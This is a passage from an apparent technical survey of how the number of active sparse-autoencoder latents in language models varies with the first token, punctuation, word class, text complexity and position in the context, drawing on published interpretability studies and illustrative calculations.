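Reconstruction errors also suggest that the first token needs few latents. Gao and colleagues found that first positions are by far the easiest to reconstruct, relative to the variation in the data. In GPT-2 small, activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last one.

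Yet when Gao and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the language model's predictions worsened more at the first position than at others, in the layers where the norm is large. They suggest that the component that makes the norm large is mainly used in later tokens' attention and isn't needed to predict the next word.

An autoencoder can reconstruct the first token's activation with little error and still lose everything specific to the word. Suppose the activation consists of a shared component of length 10 and an orthogonal component of length 1 that depends on the word. If the autoencoder reproduces only the shared component, its squared error is 1/101, or about 1%, of the activation's squared length. A low count of active latents on a first token may therefore mean that the autoencoder left out the word-specific content, not that there was none. This matters most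 where the first token is an ordinary word.

### An ordinary word in first place

Some models, including Qwen3, normally use no BOS token. The first activation then depends only on the first token, so each layer has at most one possible vector per vocabulary item at that position, or about 152,000 for Qwen3-8B. Before the amplifying block, these vectors differ as much as the tokens themselves. After it, they share a large component in nearly the same direction, and one latent can represent most of that component.

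The effect on the rest depends on how the autoencoder's designers scaled the activations. With the lengths from the last example, dividing the whole dataset by one number keeps the first word's content about as long as an ordinary activation. Latents for the word can still pass their thresholds, so the count would be one plus the number of latents that represent the word. If the designers instead scale each token to the same length, the content shrinks to about a tenth of its size. Most of its latents would then fall below their thresholds, and the count could drop close to 1.

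The language model's activation is the same in both cases, so the difference would come entirely from the preprocessing. This prediction still needs testing, because the low peaks reported by Bussmann and colleagues and by Ayonrinde belong to BOS tokens.

### A sink later in the text

A later token with a massive activation, unlike the first token, has preceding text that can influence it. Its ordinary content may therefore be richer and need more latents. However, its long component points in nearly the same direction as the first token's. An autoencoder that has learned a latent for the first token could also use it for the later token, which would keep the extra length from activating many other latents.

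Gao and colleagues found no sign of this double use in GPT-2 small, where the first-token latent takes its large value only at the first token. Either later tokens rarely have massive activations in contexts of 64 tokens, or the latent doesn't respond to them. Counting the active latents at later sinks in other models would show which is typical.

### Autoencoders trained without the first token

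Several of the most widely used collections of autoencoders leave the first token out of training. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models on all tokens except BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. They also masked these tokens when they computed their metrics, so the published mean L0 values exclude the BOS token.

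For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the whole prefix that introduces the user's message. These tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. Each attends only to itself and to earlier tokens of the prefix, so its activation never changes, as with a fixed BOS token.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope as collections with the same exclusions. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders use JumpReLU with an additional penalty that prevented latents from being active very often. This penalty would discourage a latent like the one in GPT-2 small, which was active on 30% of tokens. Such a latent is also less necessary when the training data contains no BOS tokens.

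*Qwen-Scope* instead filters training tokens by norm, which also removes later tokens with massive activations. The Gemma autoencoders exclude tokens by type, so any such later tokens would remain in their training data. *Qwen-Scope* does not specify its exact cutoff, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of the Qwen autoencoders. These autoencoders use TopK, so leaving the first token out of training cannot raise the number of latents active on it.

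No such limit applies to Gemma Scope. Its developers scaled all activations at a given layer and site by one fixed number, so a BOS activation with a large norm still has a large norm when it reaches the encoder. Training also did not push the other latents to stay inactive on it. The random-direction model from the previous section suggests how large the effect could be. If ordinary activations have a norm of 120, a norm of 3,818, the largest value in the standard model of Sun and colleagues, would activate about 7,400 of 16,384 latents. A norm of 520, from their model with sandwich normalization, would activate about 2,900.

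Gemma 2 also normalizes at the start and end of each block, so the lower figure may be the better guide. The true count could be much lower than either figure, because trained encoder directions are not random and ordinary tokens have some influence on the weights for the coordinates that become massive. The effect should also be weaker in Llama Scope, which scales every activation to a common length. A BOS token would still have an unusual direction there, but it would have the same norm as other tokens.

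The weights are public and the BOS activation is the same in every text, so running the model once on the BOS token alone would give the exact number of active latents at that position for every autoencoder in the collection.

### How one token changes the average

A very high count on a single token can noticeably raise the mean L0. If ordinary tokens have $c$ active latents on average, the first has $c_0$, and the context is $T$ tokens long, the mean is

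$$\frac{(T-1)\,c + c_0}{T} = c + \frac{c_0 - c}{T}.$$

The numbers in the table are invented. Every ordinary token has 60 active latents. The first token has either 1, as a BOS token might if the autoencoder has learned it, or 5,000, as a BOS token might if it was missing from the autoencoder's training data.

| Context length | Mean if the first token has 1 | Mean if the first token has 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
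| 64 | 59.1 | 137 |
| 128 | 59.5 | 99 |
| 1,024 | 59.9 | 65 |

A low count on the first token hardly affects the mean because it can lower the total by at most 60, whereas a high count can add thousands. In the last column, the mean falls by about a third between contexts of 128 and 1,024 tokens, although no token's count has changed. A reader could easily mistake this drop for an effect of longer context on the activations.

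The same problem arises when someone tests a released autoencoder on their own text. Suppose its developers excluded BOS tokens and published a mean L0 of 60. A user who includes these tokens and uses 128-token contexts would measure 99, and might conclude that the autoencoder fits the new text badly. Excluding the first position brings the mean back to 60. The median is 60 in every row of the table, regardless of the first token's count.

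## Punctuation, word class and text complexity

No published study seems to report how the number of active latents varies with part of speech, punctuation, line breaks, word fragments, code or how predictable the token is. The closest measurement relates the number to how common the token is. Most other evidence is about individual latents, or about what the activations at punctuation and short grammatical words contain.

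A comma might have few active latents or many. It has almost no meaning of its own, so an autoencoder should need few latents to identify it. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *SoftSAE* that a simple conjunction requires very few active concepts, while specialized terminology requires many. But an activation also holds information about earlier text. If the model stores a summary of the sentence at the comma, the autoencoder has to reconstruct that summary too, which could take more latents than an ordinary noun needs.

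### Common tokens have fewer active latents

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) contains the only count that bears directly on the question. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on short sequences that begin with a BOS token, including single tokens, and encoded the activations with a public set of ReLU autoencoders. The more common a sequence was in web text, the fewer latents were active and the lower the reconstruction error. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so the autoencoder in effect memorizes the common ones.

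Punctuation marks and function words, such as "the" and "of", are among the most common tokens, so this result suggests that few latents are active on them. However, a comma that follows only a BOS token has no sentence to summarize, so the experiment shows how many latents it takes to identify a token but not how many to represent its context.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) suggests that function words may be an exception. Of the latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that respond to a single token, only 5.7% respond to one of the 1,000 most common tokens, while 66.5% respond to one ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. The paper concludes that the model represents function words through combinations of features, so a word like "the" would activate several latents.

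The frequency bands differ greatly in size, though. Of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the top thousand make up 2% and the next 9,000 make up 18%. Per token, the top band has about three quarters as many single-token latents as the middle band and eight times as many as the band of rare tokens. These figures are therefore weak evidence that common words lack latents of their own.

### How many latents identify the current word

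Dooms and Wilhelm also built an autoencoder that does not need latents to identify the token. It adds a lookup table with one learned vector $\ell_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell_t.$$

The encoder stays the same. $\ell_t$ is initialized in proportion to the language model's activation for the token directly after BOS. The table can supply the part of the activation that depends only on the current token, leaving the latents to represent the rest.

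On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this design needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary autoencoders to match their reconstruction quality. Roughly a quarter of the active latents on an average token may therefore do little more than identify the token. This estimate is rough because the table also triples the size of the autoencoder, and the extra capacity may explain some of the improvement. A longer forum post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, supports the idea behind the table by reporting that an activation in running text is very often closer to the activation of its own token after BOS than to that of any other token after BOS, even in deep layers.

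Many individual latents also depend on particular words. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in the public autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that in 30% to 78% of the latents examined, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the latent's total activation. The percentage varied with the model, layer and dataset. The study looked only at top-ranked latents, so the range may not hold for a whole dictionary.

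The 25% saving is an average over all tokens. If activations at commas mostly represent earlier text, the table should save fewer latents at commas than at nouns. Testing this would require a selection rule that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

### Latents that track word class

Some latents respond to broad word classes. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined the frequently active latents of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with part-of-speech labels. Single classes such as verbs predicted most of these latents poorly. A combined class of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in the early layers. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

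An AUC of 0.8 implies only a small difference in the number of active latents. Suppose half the tokens in a text are content words, and a latent is active on a tenth of all tokens, always on content words. Its AUC is then 0.78. The latent is active on one content word in five, so it raises the average number of active latents on content words by 0.2, and ten such latents would raise it by 2.

Other latents may cancel even this difference. Frequently active latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one such pair at layer 2, one latent is active on words heavy in meaning and the other on function words and proper nouns. If exactly one of the two is active on each token, the pair adds one to every token's count.

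In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) report a number of latents for each of 17 word classes. They used layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and GUM, an English corpus of 252,284 tokens with part-of-speech labels. For each class, they trained a classifier on the latents' values and ranked the latents by how strongly they indicated the class. They then counted how many of the top latents they needed so that at least one was active on 95% of the tokens in that class. These counts are easy to mistake for the number of latents active on each token.

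Closed classes such as determiners and pronouns generally needed fewer latents than open classes such as nouns. The groups for all 17 classes contained 498 latents in total. A classifier that used only these latents identified word classes about as accurately as one that used the whole dictionary.

The size of a group does not determine how many of its latents are active on one token. If each of 40 nouns had its own latent, the group would contain 40 latents, but only one would be active on each noun. Bondielli and colleagues interpret the ordering mainly as a sign of how many different word forms each class contains. Their autoencoder comes from a library that follows the TopK design of Gao and colleagues, so the total number of active latents is probably about the same on every token.

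*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to a table of counts. It divides latents into five equal groups and measures how often each group is active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, function words, punctuation and conjunctions, relative to how common each category is. A suitably weighted sum over the five groups would show which categories have above-average counts of active latents, if the selection rule lets the count vary.

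### Punctuation as a store of context

The main evidence for high counts at punctuation comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*. They measured how much of the preceding text a single token's activations contain. Their method takes the activations of one token at every layer and combines them into a single vector $e_i$. A trainable copy of the language model then tries to reproduce all the text before that token from this vector. The score is

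$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the copy reproduces them well. On Wikipedia text, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, while nouns were among the highest.

The score also depends on how predictable the preceding text is, which may differ between types of token. Comparing neighbouring tokens would reduce this problem, because their preceding texts differ by only one token.

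Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed such tokens from the input and tested four models on MMLU (a set of exam questions) and BABILong (facts hidden in texts of up to 4,000 tokens). The table gives the smallest and largest loss in accuracy among the four models, in percentage points.

| Removed from the input | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Common function words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
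| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Words and marks that GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

The larger losses from removing punctuation on BABILong would be expected if punctuation stores context. But removing tokens also makes the text ungrammatical and unlike the training data, which could lower accuracy even if the tokens stored no context.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed activations rather than the text. They fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles. They set activations to zero at one layer at a time, either for all periods and question marks or for all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of 12 layers in GPT-2 small, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma.

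Even the GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which was sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The puzzles end with a question, so the question mark is the last token, where a model of this kind normally forms its answer. It may therefore matter mostly because of its position, not because it is punctuation. Periods are a better test of punctuation, and they were necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient.

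Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the activations at the first period between two puzzles, then asked about the sentence before that period. At layer 4, the DeepSeek model gave the answer matching the swapped sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was very small in Gemma. Periods seem to hold information about their sentence in some models and layers, so counts from GPT-2 autoencoders may be a poor guide to punctuation in Gemma.

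None of these experiments used an autoencoder, and a token that stores context does not necessarily have many active latents. One latent for the topic of a passage could represent much of the context, and the autoencoder might fail to reconstruct the rest. Some delimiters are also attention sinks with nearly constant activations, which would favour a low count.

### Complexity scores and the number of latents

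AdaptiveK, which sets $k$ separately for each text, gives more latents to text that a language model has rated as complex. Yao and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 training passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10. The rating combines six scores:

- conceptual density (25%)
- vocabulary (20%)
- syntax (20%)
- specialized knowledge (15%)
- logical structure (10%)
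- dependence on outside context (10%)

A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the activation of the passage's last token. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and a penalty in training keeps the weights small. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings for Pythia-70M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B. With the default settings, the predicted rating $c$ determines $k$ through an S-shaped curve:

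$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}.$$

For example, GPT-4.1-mini rated a list of French job titles 1.2. The probe predicted 3.18, so $k$ was 95. GPT-4.1-mini rated a physics text 9.1, and the probe predicted 9.19, so $k$ was 298. Only 242 latents were active on the physics text, presumably because the other selected values were not positive.

The formula sets both values of $k$, so they do not measure how many latents each text requires. The ratings also apply to whole passages, so a comma and a noun at the end of equally complex passages should have about the same $k$.

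Reconstruction quality offers a better test, and Yao and Du report that AdaptiveK reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK at the same average count. Their experiments with the steepness of the curve, however, give little sign that matching $k$ to complexity is the reason. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Steepness | Lowest $k$ | Highest $k$ | Average $k$ | Variance explained |
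|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 (default) | 96 | 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

The gap between the lowest and highest $k$ triples from the first row to the last, but the variance explained rises by only 0.004. The higher average $k$ alone should have raised it more. When Yao and Du raised the upper limit on $k$ from 320 to 480, the average rose by 99 and the variance explained by 0.025. At that rate, the 44 extra latents in the last row would add about 0.011. A control that assigned the same values of $k$ to random passages would show whether complexity matters.

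In SoftSAE, a small network predicts $k$ from the activation. It is trained to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty when the average $k$ exceeds a budget. Stępień and colleagues report that $k$ is higher for sentences that take more context and knowledge to understand. This is better evidence than AdaptiveK's counts, because the network was not trained on complexity ratings. But the activation's norm could still influence the result. Doubling the norm quadruples the squared error for the same relative error, so extra latents reduce the loss more on activations with large norms, unless the developers rescale the activations first.

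### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair comparison would count active latents on punctuation, function words and content words that are alike in other respects. Researchers could remove attention sinks, including the first token, then sort the remaining tokens into bins of similar norm, position and frequency. The difference between punctuation and content words would be

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar{n}_{\text{punct},\,b} - \bar{n}_{\text{content},\,b}\big),$$

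where $\bar{n}$ is the average count of each type in bin $b$, and the weights $w_b$ add up to 1. If commas averaged 40 active latents and nouns 60 overall, but both averaged 40 wherever their norm, position and frequency matched, $\Delta$ would be zero.

Researchers could compare the number of active latents across parts of speech using public materials. The Gemma Scope autoencoders can activate a different number of latents on each token, and GUM supplies the part-of-speech labels. Researchers would also need to report the reconstruction error for each part of speech, since a low count may occur where the reconstruction leaves out content, as at the first token. They should also repeat the measurement with autoencoders trained from different random starting points, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that do not recur across training runs often respond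 to punctuation or word fragments.

Frequency is the hardest factor to match, because no noun is as common as a comma or "the". Rarer punctuation marks, such as semicolons, could be compared with some nouns of similar frequency. Words that belong to two classes avoid the problem altogether, because the token is the same in both. For example, "drink" can be a noun or a verb, and "since" can be a preposition or a conjunction.

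To test whether stored context raises the number of active latents, researchers could rerun the language model and let a comma attend only to itself and the first token. The comma would keep its position but lose access to the sentence before it. If its number of active latents fell by more than a noun's did under the same treatment, with little change in norm, the extra latents at the comma would probably represent earlier text.

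## Change in the count as the context grows

A later token has more preceding text, so its activation might need more active latents. The most detailed curves by position, for Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 small, show reconstruction error rather than the number of active latents. In both models, later tokens are harder to reconstruct, even excluding the first token. Whether they also have more active latents depends on the rule for selecting active latents and on what the extra context adds to the activation.

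### Reconstruction error by position

Lieberum and colleagues measured the error at each position for JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The test sequences had 1,024 tokens, and special tokens such as BOS did not count. The error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the curve depends on which activations the autoencoder reconstructs:

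- In the residual stream, the error keeps rising and levels off gradually.
- For attention outputs, it also keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For feed-forward outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when it can draw on a lot of earlier text, whereas feed-forward blocks mostly process short local patterns. They found similar curves for other models, layers and dictionary sizes. They also measured how much the language model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace the activations. That curve is noisy, but the predictions seem to worsen slightly less at the first few tokens.

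Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are also harder to reconstruct in GPT-2 small, and suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. Their contexts were only 64 tokens long, so their curve corresponds to the early part of the Gemma curve. A growing norm cannot explain the rise they found, because they scaled every activation to the same norm. It could explain part of the rise in Gemma Scope, which divides all activations by a single number.

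With TopK, as in the GPT-2 autoencoders, additional features can only raise the error, because the number of active latents is fixed. The Gemma Scope autoencoders can use more latents where they help. Their training loss is the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for these curves and activations scaled to a mean squared norm of 1. Suppose a latent reconstructs a piece of the activation that has length $a$ and is perpendicular to the rest. Activating it lowers the squared error by $a^2$, so it improves the loss if

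$$a^2 > \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032.$$

A piece of the activation must be longer than about 3% of a typical activation to make a latent active. This limit is the same at every position, so a later token with more pieces over the limit should have more active latents. Shorter pieces only add to the error. The rising error in Gemma shows that the autoencoder leaves out more of the activation at later tokens, but not how many latents are active there.

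The error can rise while the count falls. In a simple example, each activation has length 1 and is the sum of equally long, perpendicular pieces, and the autoencoder has one latent for each piece and a threshold of 0.1. With 50 pieces, each has length 0.14, so 50 latents are active and the error is zero. With 150 pieces, each has length 0.08, so no latent is active. Real pieces differ in length, so the change would be less abrupt, but additional content can still push existing content below the threshold whenever the total length is fixed.

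Another, simpler explanation for the low error at the start of a text is that the autoencoder can memorize common openings. GPT-2 small has only 50,257 possible activations at a given layer directly after BOS, and about 2.5 billion one position later. Dooms and Wilhelm also use memorization to explain the low counts on common short sequences. Those counts suggest that the number of active latents rises over the first few tokens. Memorization cannot explain why the error in Gemma's residual stream continues to rise much later, where few sequences repeat exactly.

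### Content that lasts for many tokens

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately, so a latent for French has to be active on every token whose activation reflects that the passage is in French. The same applies to latents for the topic or the speaker. The number of active latents may grow as the text establishes more such facts, but it will stop growing once old facts stop applying as fast as new ones appear.

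This can be made precise. Suppose $r$ latents become active per token on average, and each stays active for a random number of consecutive tokens $D$. The expected number of active latents at position $t$ is then

$$N(t) = r \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} P(D > s),$$

which approaches $r$ times the average duration. As an invented example, let 30 new latents become active at each token and last for that token only. In addition, one long-lasting latent becomes active every ten tokens on average and has the same chance of ending at each token, with an average duration of 200 tokens.

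| Position | Single-token latents | Long-lasting latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 30.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 7.9 | 37.9 |
| 500 | 30 | 18.4 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 19.9 | 49.9 |

The count rises by two thirds and then stays nearly constant. Researchers could check for this pattern by splitting each token's active latents into those that were also active on the previous token and those that were not. In the example, only the first group grows.

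In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long latents stay active in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They counted the consecutive tokens in each period of activity, averaged these lengths for each latent and took the median over latents. The median rises with depth in all five models, although it tends to level off or fall slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the increase with depth disappeared when they shuffled the positions within each sequence, so it does not come simply from latents in deeper layers being active more often.

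If longer-lasting latents cause the count to rise, the rise should continue for more tokens in deeper layers, though the total need not be higher there. The autoencoders for Pythia, Llama and Qwen use TopK, which fixes the count, so longer durations must come with fewer new latents per token. With $k = 32$, for example, doubling the average duration from 2 to 4 tokens would reduce the number of new latents per token from 16 to 8. Only the two Gemma models, which have JumpReLU autoencoders, could show a change in the count.

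### Why more context may not need more latents

A model can also summarize earlier text instead of accumulating it. Cagnetta and Acevedo show this with a small model trained on artificial sequences of 32 tokens. A binary tree of hidden variables generates each sequence, with every variable producing two on the level below, down to the tokens at the lowest level. Once a block of 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens is complete, the variable at its top contains everything about the block that matters for later tokens.

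The first 16 tokens therefore reduce to one variable, and the first 31 to five, one each for blocks of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens. In a language like this, even 1,023 tokens would need only ten variables. The number of variables grows at most with the logarithm of the context length, and it falls whenever a large block ends.

The trained model follows this scheme fairly closely in its early and middle layers. In the third layer, the variable for the first four tokens accounts for 99% of the variance of the activation at position 4. Its share falls to 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions and disappears at position 8, where the variable for the first eight tokens accounts for 83%. A sum of separate variables leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained where one variable dominates, and up to about 45% where several overlap. An autoencoder also represents activations as sums, so its error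 might rise in the middle of a block for the same reason. Real text has no exact tree, but paragraphs and sentences may allow similar summaries.

Some latents in Gemma 2 2B seem to represent different topics in different texts, which may also keep active latents from accumulating. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls them context-binding latents. They are most prominent in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one latent of a pair at layer 12 is active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the same two latents is active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

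To test whether these directions affect the model, the researchers pushed its activations towards one latent or the other and had it continue the text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like passages where the first latent was active or passages where the other was. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the second model could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% of cases when they came from other texts. This suggests that the latents' meaning depends on the context, although the study could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If a change of topic only turns off one latent of a pair and turns on the other, the number of active latents stays the same however many topics the text covers.

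The latents may not capture other long-lasting content. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed the contribution of every active latent from a stretch of text, the similarity between activations at different positions fell by only 44% to 68%. The rest lies in parts of the activations that the autoencoders do not reconstruct. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar result in BatchTopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Adding a weighted copy of the latents' values from earlier tokens reduced the error on later ones, but only if the earlier tokens came from the same document. Some content apparently persists in the activation after its latents are no longer active, which would raise the error at later tokens without raising the count.

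### Latents that track position

In the GPT-2 small autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, how often the two most frequently active latents are active depends on token position. One is active on about 40% of tokens, and more often later in the context. The other is active on about 35%, and more often on early tokens, except the first. Together they contribute only about 0.75 active latents per token on average. They can change the average count at a given position by at most two, and by much less if their opposite trends cancel.

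A third common latent may add slightly to the count at later tokens. It is active on about 20% of tokens and responds most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chapter numbers. Text can only repeat what came before it, so this latent should be more useful later in a context. With TopK, however, the count is fixed, so this latent can only displace another.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for similar latents in Gemma 2 2B, using 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. For each frequently active latent, the researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed along its decoder direction and correlated this with the distance from the start of the context, the last line break or the last full stop. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole context occur throughout the model.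 Sentence and paragraph latents reset at each boundary, so they cannot cause a steady rise in the count over a long text.

Latents that track the whole context could make the count rise as the context grows, but pairs of latents with opposite directions limit this effect. Suppose the component along a pair's shared line moves steadily from $-3$ to $3$, and each latent needs a value above 1 in its own direction to be active. The early latent is active in the first third of the context, neither is active in the middle third, and the late latent is active in the last third. The pair therefore adds 1, then 0, then 1 to the count, which is a dip rather than a rise. The correlations do not show whether a dip or a rise is typical, because they use the direction of the activation whether or not the latent passed its threshold.

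Position is easiest to study at the input to the first layer. A GPT-2-style model adds a learned position vector $p_t$ to the vector $e_t$ of the current token, so the activation is

$$x_t = e_t + p_t.$$

At this point the activation contains no information from earlier tokens, so any trend in the count must come from $p_t$ or from a change in which words occur. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, found fewer positional latents than positions. Most of these latents cover a range of positions, because neighbouring position vectors are very similar and a separate latent for each would be redundant. If these ranges overlap equally throughout the context, a late token has about as many active positional latents as an early one.

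In GPT-2 small, the position vectors also affect how strongly latents respond. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* reports that the latents' average values rise and fall in about two waves over the model's 1,024 positions, or four waves in layers 1 to 3. Removing or shuffling the position vectors eliminated the pattern. These are average values, not counts, but with a fixed threshold, a wave in the values could cause a wave in the count. A 128-token context would cover only about a quarter of one of the longer waves, so the count might seem to rise or fall steadily because of the position vectors rather than the amount of context.

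### Spurious activations and overlap between translations

Later tokens might also have more active latents because more latents activate falsely. Chughtai and Lau describe a latent for arrows such as "->" that also activates on the word fragment "leep" late in the context. The position vector apparently adds enough to the latent's score to activate it without an arrow. If many latents activate falsely at late positions, the count will rise even when there is no additional content to represent.

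Researchers at Anthropic considered this possibility while comparing translations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), they report that the overlap between the features active on a text and on its translation grows with the length of the sample. (Features are the units of Anthropic's dictionaries, comparable to latents.) They measured overlap as the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one:

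$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The researchers considered two explanations. Longer samples might have more spurious activations, or more features that depend on position rather than meaning. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and this representation might be similar in both languages.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic compared only the first or only the last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. Average sentence length does not change over a paragraph, so sample length no longer affects the comparison. Feature overlap was usually higher for the last sentences than for the first. When Anthropic paired sentences from unrelated paragraphs, overlap was lower for the last sentences. Features that activate late in any text would have increased the overlap in both cases, so the results favour the second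 explanation, although Anthropic presents them as preliminary.

Neither result tells us whether more features are active in later sentences. The invented figures below assume 60 active features in every sentence:

| Pair | Shared in first sentences | Overlap | Shared in last sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 24 | 25% | 40 | 50% |
| Unrelated paragraphs | 15 | 14% | 10 | 9% |

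The overlap changes as Anthropic describes, but the number of active features stays at 60. The later sentences use more features specific to their own subject. The comparison is also between whole sentences, whose feature sets probably combine features from several tokens, so the size of a set is not a per-token count.

Some spurious activations may still accumulate. If they differ from text to text, they reduce the overlap by adding features that are active in only one of the texts. This could contribute to the lower overlap between unrelated last sentences. Between translations, the growth in shared meaning would have to outweigh this effect.

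### Positions beyond the training length

A rise in the count at late positions may also reflect the autoencoder's training data. Bussmann and colleagues trained their GPT-2 small autoencoders on sequences of at most 128 tokens, while the model accepts 1,024. In a full-length text, seven eighths of the positions are therefore outside the autoencoders' training range.

GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so activations beyond position 128 contain components that were absent from the autoencoder's training data. With a threshold rule, the number of active latents at these positions is poorly controlled, while TopK may select the wrong latents and increase the reconstruction error. The same problems occur at the first token if it was left out of training. The arrow latent is an example of the kind of mistake to expect, although latents can also make mistakes within the training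 range.

Even a moderate failure would dominate the average because it affects most positions, not just the first. If tokens up to position 128 each have 60 active latents and later tokens each have 120, the mean over 1,024 tokens is 112.5.

The early rise in error in Gemma has a different cause, because it happens within the first few tokens, and training sequences of any reasonable length include those positions. The cause of the slow rise that follows in the residual stream is less certain. Both growing context and a smaller share of training data at late positions could contribute.

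Two tests could separate these effects. Researchers could train one autoencoder on 128-token sequences and another on 1,024-token sequences, then count active latents on the same texts. If the counts match up to position 128 and diverge afterwards, the training length is responsible. Researchers could also give a 100-token text the position vectors for positions 501 to 600 instead of 1 to 100. The amount of context would stay the same, so any change in the count would come from position. This second test is harder to interpret, because the shift may also change what the language model computes. In *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, removing or shuffling the position vectors worsened the model's predictions, so a small shift would be safer than a large one.

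It would be better evidence that longer context activates more latents if the count still rose within the range of context lengths used in training, on tokens matched for norm and frequency. Such a rise might accompany the growth in effective rank that other studies report for long contexts, but either could occur without the other.

### Autoencoders that carry content forward

Several newer designs treat slowly changing content separately. Temporal SAEs reserve part of the dictionary, 20% in the comparison below, for high-level content. A training penalty pushes these latents toward similar values on neighbouring tokens. Latents are still activated separately for each token, so a topic that lasts for 100 tokens adds to the count at all 100.

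*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* instead gives each latent a memory. The encoder first selects latents for the current token with BatchTopK and then combines their values $a_j$ with what remains from earlier tokens:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the carried values $h_j$. Each latent has a learned persistence $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. Without new input, a latent with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ keeps 37% of its value after 100 tokens, while one with $\lambda_j = 0.5$ keeps less than 0.1% after ten. Most latents in the trained autoencoders decay quickly, but a few decay slowly.

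This design has two counts, one for latents the encoder selects on the current token and one for non-zero values in the carried state. The table gives averages for autoencoders with 16,384 latents and a BatchTopK budget of 20.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| Temporal SAE | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Persistent SAE, newly selected | 22.3 | 22.6 |
| Persistent SAE, carried state | about 400 to 500 | about 400 to 500 |

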